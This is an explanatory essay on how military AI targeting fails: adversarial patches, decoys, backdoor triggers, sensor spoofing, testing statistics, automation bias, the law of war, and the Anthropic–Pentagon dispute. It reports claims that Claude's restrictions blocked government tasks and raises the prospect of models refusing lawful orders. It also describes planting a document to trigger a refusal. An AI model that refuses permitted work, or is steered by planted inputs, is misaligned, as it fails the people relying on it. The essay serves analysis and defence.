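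Guarantees designed for patches can do better. One method classifies many versions of the image, each with a different part covered. If the classifier gives the same answer for every version, no single patch small enough to fit under the cover can have decided it, because at least one version hid the patch completely. But developers have to choose the cover's size in advance, and stripes across a whole truck would exceed it.

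### When do two sensors help?

Engineers can also combine a camera with a thermal sensor or a radar, an approach called sensor fusion. Suppose a camera and a thermal sensor each miss 20% of tanks and report a tank at 5% of empty sites, with independent errors. The combined system's error rates depend on the rule for combining the two sensors' reports.

| Rule | Tanks missed | Empty sites reported as tanks |
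|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 20% | 5% |
| Report if either sensor detects a tank | 4% | 9.75% |
| Report only if both detect one | 36% | 0.25% |

The rule also determines how much work the enemy has to do. If one sensor's report is enough, an enemy has to fool both sensors to hide a tank, but a decoy needs to fool only one. If the software requires both reports, hiding a tank becomes easier and using a decoy becomes harder. An air-defence battery that might miss a missile and a drone that might attack a lorry by mistake should therefore probably use different rules.

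These gains depend on the sensors making independent errors. If the thermal sensor misses 60% of the tanks that the camera misses, instead of 20%, the two together miss 12% of tanks instead of 4%. Thick smoke or a heavy net can block both light and heat. An enemy can also look for one deception that works on several sensors. In 2021, Yulong Cao and colleagues designed 3D-printed objects whose shapes hid them from self-driving software that combined a camera with lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

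Different sensors may also rely on the same data later in the system. If a drone uses its satellite position to match camera and radar detections to a map, one false signal can put both in the wrong place. A shared database is worse, because sensors that work perfectly may still not reveal its errors. A camera, a thermal sensor and a radar would all have confirmed that there was a building at the Minab coordinates. If the software then looked up what the building was, it would have found the same outdated entry whichever sensor had detected it.

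### How many clean trials are enough?

No defence removes every error, so testers have to estimate how often the system still fails. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

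This rule requires testers only to draw their trials from the same mix of conditions that the system will meet in use, not to try every combination. Even so, showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which at ten field trials a day would take more than eight years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. Keeping Patriot's mistakes to 1% of its engagements in Iraq would have required an error rate below one in 450,000 sorties, and showing that in advance would have taken about 1.35 million trials without a failure.

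Simulation can supply the trials quickly, but the results depend on the simulator's accuracy, and tests on simulated cars were a poor guide to which camouflage would work on a toy car. Counting video frames can also exaggerate how much testing has been done. A drone that films a truck for 17 minutes records about 30,000 frames, but if the truck, road and weather stay the same, those frames may provide little more evidence than a single trial.

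The 3/n bound no longer holds when an enemy changes the inputs, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't help. A detector with a hidden trigger, such as the yellow square on a launcher's roof, could pass all 30,000 trials and still miss every launcher the enemy paints with it.

### What a hostile tester adds

A red team is a group with permission to imitate an enemy's attacks. It looks for a way to make a system fail, whereas random trials estimate how often the system fails. KataGo's ring weakness shows why armies need both, since hardly anyone would have found it by chance in ordinary games.

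If the red team succeeds, it proves that a weakness exists and usually shows developers how to reproduce it. If it fails, the result is much harder to interpret, because the system may be strong or the team may have lacked time, skill or a copy of the model. No statistical bound like 3/n covers attacks that nobody thought of. A useful report therefore states the team's skills, resources and access to the model, and how long each attack took, so that commanders can judge whether an enemy could do the same.

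Red teams can attack more than the model. Nathaniel Bastian, a US Army officer who manages such work at DARPA, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that researchers had focused too much on the model. An enemy could instead manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data the developers use or the links between the system's parts. A classifier with high robust accuracy does little good if someone can replace the video before it reaches the classifier.

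### What did GARD produce?

DARPA's first large programme on the problem was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). DARPA's *GARD* page describes attacks that became more effective against defences while needing less and less knowledge of the model.

The programme's most visible products were tools for testing. One was Armory, software that lets researchers test a defence against known attacks, then change the scenario and repeat the test (DARPA, 2021). Its attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a code library that began outside GARD and that the programme developed further. ExecutiveGov (2021) reported that GARD also used a public collection of images of physical patches, and that its manager wanted to teach researchers to avoid common mistakes in evaluating their own defences. That was probably as useful as another defence, because many published defences had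 failed.

DARPA planned to wind GARD down in fiscal 2024. DARPA's Matt Turek told DefenseScoop (2024) that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against physical attacks and added noise, and that the Pentagon's AI office had received some of its tools. Even state-of-the-art defences have limits, since the best ImageNet model gets only 62% of attacked pictures right. GARD also did not establish how well military systems would withstand attacks. In March 2025, DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) quoted Bastian as saying that there was no well-developed way to assess the AI systems already on the battlefield. It added that most demonstrations of attacks were done in laboratories, where researchers had full access to the model and data. These demonstrations might therefore overstate the danger in the field and also miss parts of it.

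### SABER's tests, so far without results

DARPA is trying to close this gap with a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). It aims to build a model red team that combines physical deception, cyberattacks and electronic warfare, and to test it on real autonomous vehicles. SIGNAL Media describes four stages over about two years: four months of planning, nine months of exercises against uncrewed ground vehicles, nine months against drones, and a short period to write up the lessons.

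SABER had started awarding contracts by early 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems in February, for work on vehicles that could enter service within one to three years. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. Together, the two awards are worth about 1.1% of NGA's $700 million contract for labelling images.

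No results from the exercises appear to be public. If the two years began in February 2026, the ground-vehicle exercises would run until about March 2027 and the drone exercises until the end of 2027. DARPA may also keep the most useful findings secret, since an enemy could learn from them what works.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the programme to discriminative AI, meaning software that classifies or detects things. The programme allows attacks on the computers that run a model but excludes language models. Even a complete success would therefore reveal little about the Claude model in Maven or the chatbot that misread a ship's manifest.

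### Fewer testers, more to test

New research on attacks protects soldiers only if someone applies it to their weapons. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the Pentagon's independent check on those weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office had 45 by September.

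The number of weapon programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later. Some programmes had finished testing, some had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. But each post now covers nearly four programmes on average, up from about two.

*Weapon Systems Testing* (GAO, 2026) reports that the staff who remained after the reorganisation of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise for some programmes. Staff pointed to gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate that dealt with emerging technologies, though DOT&E created a new cyber unit. The GAO found a higher risk of undetected faults, but it did not find a case in which one had reached the troops.

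American law still requires operational and live-fire tests for major weapons. But DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, has no formal mandate to oversee projects that use a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such projects. DOT&E staff told the GAO that the armed services could use this route to avoid tests.

Other testing rules are easier to set aside. According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any testing requirement not written into law. The strategy also requires the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. Testers would need to run 1,000 independent trials a day to show within those 30 days that a new model fails less than once in 10,000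 uses. A computer could easily run that many, but someone would have to know the correct answer for each trial.

The office that promotes responsible use of AI is even smaller. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), it had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan remained incomplete in April. The department reported 378 uses of AI in February. The individual services and agencies carry out most of the work, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, so the office's three staff don't have to check every use. But the council that brings those bodies together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and the principles they are supposed to follow come from a memo, which is not binding in the way a formal instruction is.

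The Pentagon has also asked for better testing tools. In March it requested software that could test any company's model, simulate failing networks and run automated attacks (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*). The software would also compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. Maven's team lacked that comparison when it tried to say whether its algorithms were better than human analysts.

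### Is it better to field first and fix later?

Hegseth defended the faster approach in a November 2025 speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, buying an imperfect weapon may be less dangerous than sending soldiers to fight without it. The war in Ukraine offers some support for this. If models there have to change every week because Russian tactics do, an eight-year test would certify software against tactics the enemy no longer uses. Strictly speaking, every retraining also resets the count of clean trials to zero, and no test range can fully reproduce an enemy's tricks.

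The strength of this argument depends on how quickly someone would notice a fault. For example, a force might make 1,000 strikes a month using software that picks the wrong target in 1% of them. A new version should lower that rate to 0.2%, but there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault that raises the rate to 10%. Three months of testing would reveal any such fault, but the old version would cause 30 wrong strikes in that time.

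If the force fields the new version at once and it is sound, it causes six wrong strikes in those three months. If it is faulty and the force goes back to the old version after a month, there are 120 wrong strikes in total. The average is about 17, so fielding first is better. But if nobody notices the fault for three months, the faulty version causes 300 wrong strikes. The average then rises to about 35, so testing first is better.

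When a new jammer makes a drone crash, the operator sees it and can report it the same day. Developers can fix such faults quickly, at the cost of a few cheap drones. Fast updating is least reliable for errors that go unreported. No one reports a truck that the software never flags, and a civilian vehicle burnt out behind enemy lines may go unreported too. Fast updating also depends on continuous monitoring, which some of the Pentagon's AI projects may lack. Officials on six of the ten projects in the GAO's survey said their teams had already identified risks in operational use, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

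A War on the Rocks essay supports removing old rules but argues that rushed evaluation can also slow adoption, because soldiers stop using a system when nobody has identified how it fails. Maven's first analysts in Somalia stopped using it for this reason. The essay also notes that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for initial demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which suggests that testing rules were not the only cause of delay.

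Developers can test updates and still release them quickly. They could save every deception that fooled an earlier version, test each new version against all of them overnight, and then release it to a few units before the rest. This would catch old weaknesses that retraining had brought back and limit the damage from new ones, though it wouldn't establish a failure rate of one in 10,000. The GAO recommends a similar approach for weapons in general, with testers involved from the start and tests repeated as the design changes. It found that Pentagon policy includes some of this approach for software and urgent purchases, but very little of it for the major and middle-tier programmes that receive most of the department's weapons spending.

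## What do these failures mean for decisions to kill?

In an invented example, a drone photographs 1,000 vehicles, one of which is a rocket launcher. Its software flags 95% of launchers, but also 1% of other vehicles. On average, it flags 0.95 launchers and about ten other vehicles (999 × 0.01). Only about 9% of the flagged vehicles are launchers, even though the software classifies 99% of all the vehicles correctly.

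The enemy now camouflages the real launcher, which cuts its chance of detection to 40%, and adds five decoys, which the software flags as launchers 95% of the time. On average the software flags 0.4 launchers, 4.75 decoys and, as before, ten ordinary vehicles, so the share of flagged vehicles that are launchers falls to about 3%. Overall accuracy falls only from 99.0% to 98.5%, because nearly all the vehicles are still ordinary.

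An average error rate depends on the mix of vehicles in the test, but on a battlefield the enemy helps choose the mix. Even if the software never mistook an ordinary vehicle for a launcher, the share of its flags that were right would fall from 100% to about 8% once the enemy reacted.

The attacker's response to camouflage can endanger civilians, even if the decoys themselves stand harmlessly in an empty field. A commander who wants to find the hidden launcher may lower the software's threshold for reporting a target. If that raises the false alarm rate from 1% to 5%, the software will flag 50 of every 1,000 ordinary vehicles instead of ten.

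### The same fault in different weapons

A false alarm on a screen does not kill anyone by itself. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a faulty system could do before a person can correct it. This harm depends on the size of the warhead, the number of shots, the speed and range of the weapon, and how long it takes someone to step in.

His comparison of the HARM missile and the Harpy also includes two hypothetical radar-hunting drones, one that asks a person to approve each shot and one that doesn't. All four could use the same seeker and software. For a rough estimate, assume that a faulty seeker finds a friendly or civilian radar to attack about once per hour of searching, and that the drone carries six missiles and flies for 12 hours.

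| Weapon | Time in the air | Shots | Average wrong hits per weapon | Average wrong hits from ten weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | 4.5 minutes | 1 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| Harpy | 2.5 hours | 1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Drone that needs no approval | 12 hours | 6 | 6 | 60 |

The figure for HARM is probably too high, because its seeker searches only a small area for only part of the flight. A pilot who sees one HARM go wrong can also stop firing them, whereas the operators of ten Harpies may be unable to recall those already in the air.

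The drone that asks for approval would send its operator an image of the radar and its surroundings. The operator might see that the radar belongs to an airport and refuse. An operator who approved one wrong target could still prevent the other five shots if somebody discovered the mistake in time. Scharre concedes that people may not notice a failure until after it has happened, so he describes the operator as a way to limit the damage.

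A pilot firing a HARM considers one radar and can take account of the houses beside it, whereas someone launching a Harpy has to judge whether an attack on any radar in a wide area would be acceptable. A drone can return to base, so it can patrol before fighting starts. A fault in an armed drone that can attack without human approval could therefore start the fighting.

The comparison assumes that all the weapons make mistakes at the same rate. If the drone's seeker found a wrong target once in 1,000 hours instead of once an hour, the drone would average 0.012 wrong hits, fewer than the faulty HARM. Damage potential describes how bad a failure could be, but a commander also needs to know how likely it is. Clean trials can't show that, however many are run, if an enemy changes the inputs.

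### A hundred copies of one mistake

If 100 drones fly together on each mission, and each has a 1% chance of attacking a friendly vehicle, they will make one wrong attack per mission on average, whether or not their errors are independent. If the errors are independent, ten or more wrong attacks will happen in fewer than one mission in a million. But if all the errors have the same cause, such as a paint colour that fools every copy of the software, 99 missions out of 100 will have no wrong attacks, and on the other one all 100 drones will attack their own side. Readers can't tell these two cases apart from a test report that gives only the average.

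The difference matters because a government can apologise and pay compensation for one wrong strike, but a hundred at the same moment could look like the start of a war. An enemy who has found a way to fool the software can also wait to do so until most of the fleet is in the air.

Scharre is only partly right that soldiers, unlike copies of a program, seldom all make the same mistake. The Patriot crews of 2003 had all learned to trust the system, and everyone who reviewed the Minab school apparently relied on the same database entry. People's errors vary most when they have different information and are free to disagree.

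One advantage of identical software is that developers can apply a fix to every copy, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers one by one. A force could also fly a mix of models from different companies, so that no single trick fools them all. That would help less if the companies trained their models on similar pictures, since patterns designed to fool one detector often fool others.

### Stanislav Petrov and the USS Vincennes

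On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He couldn't have launched anything himself, but if he had confirmed the attack, Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide how to respond. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the flames of rockets.

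Petrov later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, that the satellite system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The system could not have applied his first reason, because its software detected bright points and had no way to assess whether an attacker would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. An enemy who knew how he reasoned could have deceived him by launching only five missiles first.

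Petrov's case is usually compared with that of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The airliner was climbing, and the ship's Aegis combat system recorded this correctly, but the crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them. The cruiser fired two missiles about seven minutes after the airliner's takeoff.

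The Navy's inquiry into the Vincennes incident, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, although people often cite the case as a warning about automation. The inquiry blamed the misreading on stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. The design of the displays also contributed, because the large screens did not show altitude and sailors had to read a series of numbers on a small display to work out whether the aircraft was climbing.

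Some later analysts think a track number also misled the crew. The system had given the airliner a new number and assigned the old one to a distant American aircraft that really was descending. If the captain asked about the old number, he would have received accurate information about the American aircraft instead of the airliner.

Both Petrov and the cruiser's crew relied on expectations from outside the machine, but only Petrov's turned out to be right. The crew's expectation was reasonable, because they knew that F-14s flew from Bandar Abbas and had heard warnings of an attack. A person's independent judgment is a valuable check on software only if the judgment is good. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was following the same airliner and concluded that it was not a threat, which supports Scharre's point that people in the same situation can reach different conclusions. Both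 cases are famous for how they ended, so they don't show how often people correct a machine's errors.

### How often does a reviewer notice?

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it with a simulated flying task. Students watched gauges and had to respond to certain events. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the researchers told them that the gauges were completely reliable.

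The students who had the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to point out, while those without it missed only 3%. When the aid gave wrong advice that the gauges contradicted, the students followed it about 65% of the time. Everyone had the correct information in front of them, so the students with the aid seem to have relied on it instead of checking for themselves.

The results apply only roughly to soldiers, who have more training and more at stake, but they indicate what is possible. An operator who accepted wrong advice at that rate would approve six or seven of the ten ordinary vehicles that the software flagged among the first 1,000. A careful operator who rejected 90% of the false flags and kept 90% of the correct ones would raise the share of launchers among the approved targets from 9% to 46%. Human review can therefore be very useful, but its value depends on how well people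 do it, which the phrase "human in the loop" doesn't describe.

In follow-up experiments, Skitka and her colleagues found that two people working together made about as many errors as one, so adding a second signature may not improve review much. Accountability may help, since participants who knew that they would have to answer for their accuracy made fewer errors. An army could also have operators examine an image before they see the software's label for it, though this would take longer.

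In an experiment closer to targeting, published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered them advice from either a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. People with a little knowledge were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more likely to rely on AI too much, if it taught them what the software can do but not how it fails. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the experiment can't show how a tired crew would behave under attack.

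Time also limits human review. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. A single team approving all of them in that time would have had an average of 86 seconds for each. Several teams presumably shared the work, but nobody has published how long each approval took.

### Could machines still make fewer mistakes than frightened people?

The Vincennes case is one of the better arguments for giving machines more authority, because a program that followed the recorded altitude would have had less reason to fire. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist whom Scharre cites, argued in 2015 that armed robots could reduce civilian casualties and that a ban would be premature. Robots do not feel fear or anger. In a 2006 US Army mental-health survey of troops in Iraq, about 10% of soldiers and Marines said they had mistreated civilians, and troops with high levels of anger were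 more likely to have done so.

Arkin's most convincing point is about self-defence. A soldier who waits to identify an approaching figure may die, but an army can accept the loss of a drone that waits. The argument works less well for air defence, because an incoming missile can kill people in the base behind a battery even if the battery has no crew. The absence of anger also does not protect civilians from a commander who sets the software to attack them, an order that soldiers sometimes refuse.

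Scharre accepts that autonomous systems may outperform people under normal conditions. He compares them with cars. American drivers killed more than 30,000 people a year when he wrote, and he thought better automation could save many lives. But cars drive millions of miles a day on public roads, and their crashes leave records that researchers can count. Weapons are used much less often, against people trying to fool them, and in places where the attacker may never learn what it hit.

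Public evidence about targeting is sparse and mixed. Maven identified objects less accurately than human analysts, but it detected the shepherd in the drone video much sooner. Both results are about recognition, not the decision to fire, which also depends on orders, rules and the surroundings.

A convincing test would show the same scenes to people alone, to software alone and to people using the software. The people would need to be as tired and hurried as operators are in war. A red team would prepare some of the scenes after studying both the software and the operators, because enemies can deceive people too, as Ukraine did with wooden rocket launchers. Testers would count attacks on civilians separately from wasted shots.

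A trial comparing how often people and software wrongly attack civilian vehicles would be feasible, but no armed force has published one. If people wrongly attacked 2% of the vehicles and the software 1%, each would have to judge about 2,300 vehicles for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The trial would show which made fewer errors on average in the scenes tested, but not whether one trick could make a whole fleet fail together, so software with the lower average might still carry the greater risk of a disaster.

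### What the law requires of an attacker

The main rules for attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds every country.

Under the principle of distinction, armed forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the protocol requires the attacker to presume that they are, and a similar presumption covers objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools. The protocol gives no percentage for how sure an attacker must be. But a commander who destroyed every vehicle that the software flagged in the first example would expect ten out of eleven to be something other than a launcher, and it is hard to see how that could be lawful. The commander could lawfully use the same flags to choose where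 to send a drone for a closer look.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. If half of the apparent launchers in a town are wooden decoys, a strike on any one of them offers half the expected advantage, but the expected harm to civilians is the same. An attacker who knows about the decoys should therefore accept less civilian harm per strike than if all the launchers were real.

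Attackers must also take precautions by doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military and cancelling an attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't. Nobody can cancel a drone's attack once the drone has lost its radio link, so its operators have to meet this duty largely before launch, by choosing an area with few civilians, a short flight and a narrow list of targets. These limits also reduce the damage the weapon can do.

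The law judges commanders on the information they had at the time. After German troops laid waste to northern Norway, a tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted their general, Lothar Rendulic, on that charge because he had honestly, though wrongly, believed that the situation required it. A commander might plead that the software had identified a tank with 95% confidence. That plea would be reasonable if tests in similar conditions had shown that such identifications were usually right, but weak if the commander knew, or should have known, that the model's confidence scores were unreliable in those conditions. An attacker must also use information that is reasonably available, which at Minab would have included the school's own website.

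Article 36 of the protocol requires countries to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare before using them, to find out whether international law would forbid their use in some or all circumstances. This requirement fits learned models badly because, if developers retrain a model every week, the version in use will soon differ from the one that the lawyers reviewed. Reviewers could instead approve a set of limits and tests that every update must meet.

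The second difficulty is that a government may not regard software that only gives advice as a weapon. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued in the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law* that countries should review decision-support systems as well. She seems right, at least about systems that recommend targets, since an error in one can kill as many people as an error in a missile.

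### Who answers when an enemy redirects the weapon?

The law allows ruses of war, including camouflage, decoys and false information. It forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by tricking them into believing that the law protects someone or something. Soldiers who fake a surrender and then open fire commit perfidy. A pattern that makes a tank invisible to a detector is an ordinary ruse. Lawyers could argue about whether a pattern that makes a tank register as an ambulance is perfidy, since the pattern deceives a program but any person can see the tank.

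Neither rule fully covers a trick that redirects an enemy's weapon at civilians. In 2024, Jonathan Kwik examined such countermeasures in the *International Review of the Red Cross* and noted that they make it unclear whether the attacker is the side using the weapon or the side deceiving it. He proposed that an attacker's legal responsibilities should pass to the people who deploy a countermeasure if they can foresee that it will redirect the weapon at civilians.

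The proposal gives sensible results in three cases. Someone who paints stripes on a truck so that a drone flies past it has no reason to expect the drone to hit a civilian truck instead, and the drone's operators remain the attackers. Someone who puts a pattern on a school bus so that drones classify it as a tank has in effect aimed the drones at the bus. The case of a spoofer who shifts a missile's position by 500 metres falls in between, and depends largely on whether the spoofer is defending an isolated base or one in the middle of a city.

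The test's weakness is that people can't easily foresee what an enemy's learned model will do, when even its developers often can't. An army could also avoid responsibility by deliberately not finding out. But defenders also have a separate duty to take feasible precautions to protect the civilians under their control, so they shouldn't place decoys beside blocks of flats.

Being tricked does not automatically excuse the side that fired. An American commander could hardly call such tricks unforeseeable, because American policy has long treated deception as something to expect. The 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failures that may lead to an unintended engagement, which is an attack on people or objects that the operators did not intend to hit.

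A country has to answer for the acts of its armed forces even if nobody intended the result, and may owe compensation. Convicting a person of a war crime normally requires proof that they acted with intent or knowledge, which someone who makes an honest mistake doesn't have. Commanders can also be guilty if they fail to prevent crimes by their subordinates, but software isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime. A country may therefore be liable for a mistaken strike by an autonomous weapon even though no person is guilty of a crime. That is also true of many mistaken strikes by people, but machine-learning software makes it harder to find out who should have known better.

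### American policy

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets guidelines meant to make failures less likely and less harmful. It requires tests in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. A weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. These requirements are close to the right ones, but they depend on testing staff, which the Pentagon has since cut.

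On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon had published no new version by the end of that month. CSIS proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs other weapons. The operator's click would still keep Maven outside that definition. But if the Pentagon removed the click, the new wording would make clear that the directive's tests applied to Maven itself as well as to the drones and missiles it directs.

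The Pentagon is at least considering that step. In April it approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, which it has not released. Bloomberg reviewed a copy. Its article, which NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, reports that the doctrine foresees a move from people starting each action to AI systems starting actions while people monitor them. The doctrine says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

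A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, so this doesn't contradict the doctrine, which describes a possible future. But people who only monitor a system have the same task as the crew of a Patriot in automatic mode, and the experiments on automation bias suggest they will miss many errors.

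### Two meetings in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The members decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* points out that there is no agreed definition of the weapons.

In September 2026, a group of government experts finished a nonbinding text that could become the basis of a treaty. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* summarises a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day. They removed a requirement that people review the targets AI identifies before an attack, as well as language saying that autonomous weapons must be "predictable" and "reliable". According to Human Rights Watch, the final version also lost its references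 to explaining and tracing a system's decisions. It still states that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts systems that can't operate within the laws of war.

Deleting target review and traceability matters more than deleting "reliable" and "predictable". "Reliable" means little without a number and a description of the conditions, and no number would cover tricks that nobody has thought of. "Predictable" could rule out almost every complex weapon or none, depending on how strictly it is read. The requirement to review targets was more concrete, since an inspector could at least check whether anyone had looked. Without traceable records, investigators may never learn whether a wrong strike came from a fault, a stale database or an enemy's deception.

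The convention's review conference ended early on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that countries instead gave the expert group two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible.

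About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In October, a UN General Assembly committee had approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations. Support is broad, but it doesn't include some of the countries most likely to build the weapons.

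The International Committee of the Red Cross said that the conference had missed an opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and limits on all others. A ban on targeting people would be easier to apply than a ban on unpredictability, because officials can usually tell what a weapon is meant to attack but cannot always predict what it will hit.

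### Anthropic's objection and the Pentagon's answer

In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, partly over the reliability of AI, ended up in court. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow two, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He accepted that the military must make operational decisions and said the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

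In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars contractors from using its products in their work for the Pentagon. He argued that restrictions built into a model could make military operations fail. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld his decision two to one on 25 September. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of models shutting down unexpectedly during an important operation.

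The judges had some evidence for this. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* says the opinion cited tasks that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from performing for government users, and a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an operation overseas. The majority thought the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions, but held that the law concerns what Anthropic does, whatever its reasons.

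Anthropic and the Pentagon both objected to unreliable software, but Anthropic feared an attack on the wrong target, while the Pentagon feared that there would be no attack when it needed one. The Pentagon's worry matters most in air defence, where the people a weapon protects can die if it doesn't fire. Anthropic's matters most when a drone is searching a road that civilians use, because not firing there usually means no more than a missed truck.

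An enemy that knew what Claude refuses to do could plant a document designed to trigger a refusal, just as it might plant one to hide a warehouse. Removing the restrictions would prevent that attack, but it would not make Claude better at recognising targets. Neither side has published tests showing how often Claude chooses wrong targets or refuses lawful orders, and the ruling did not depend on whether the model was fit to control weapons.

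Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop sabotage by foreign enemies, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. In a separate case in August, a federal judge in California had ruled that the administration unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear its case, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).
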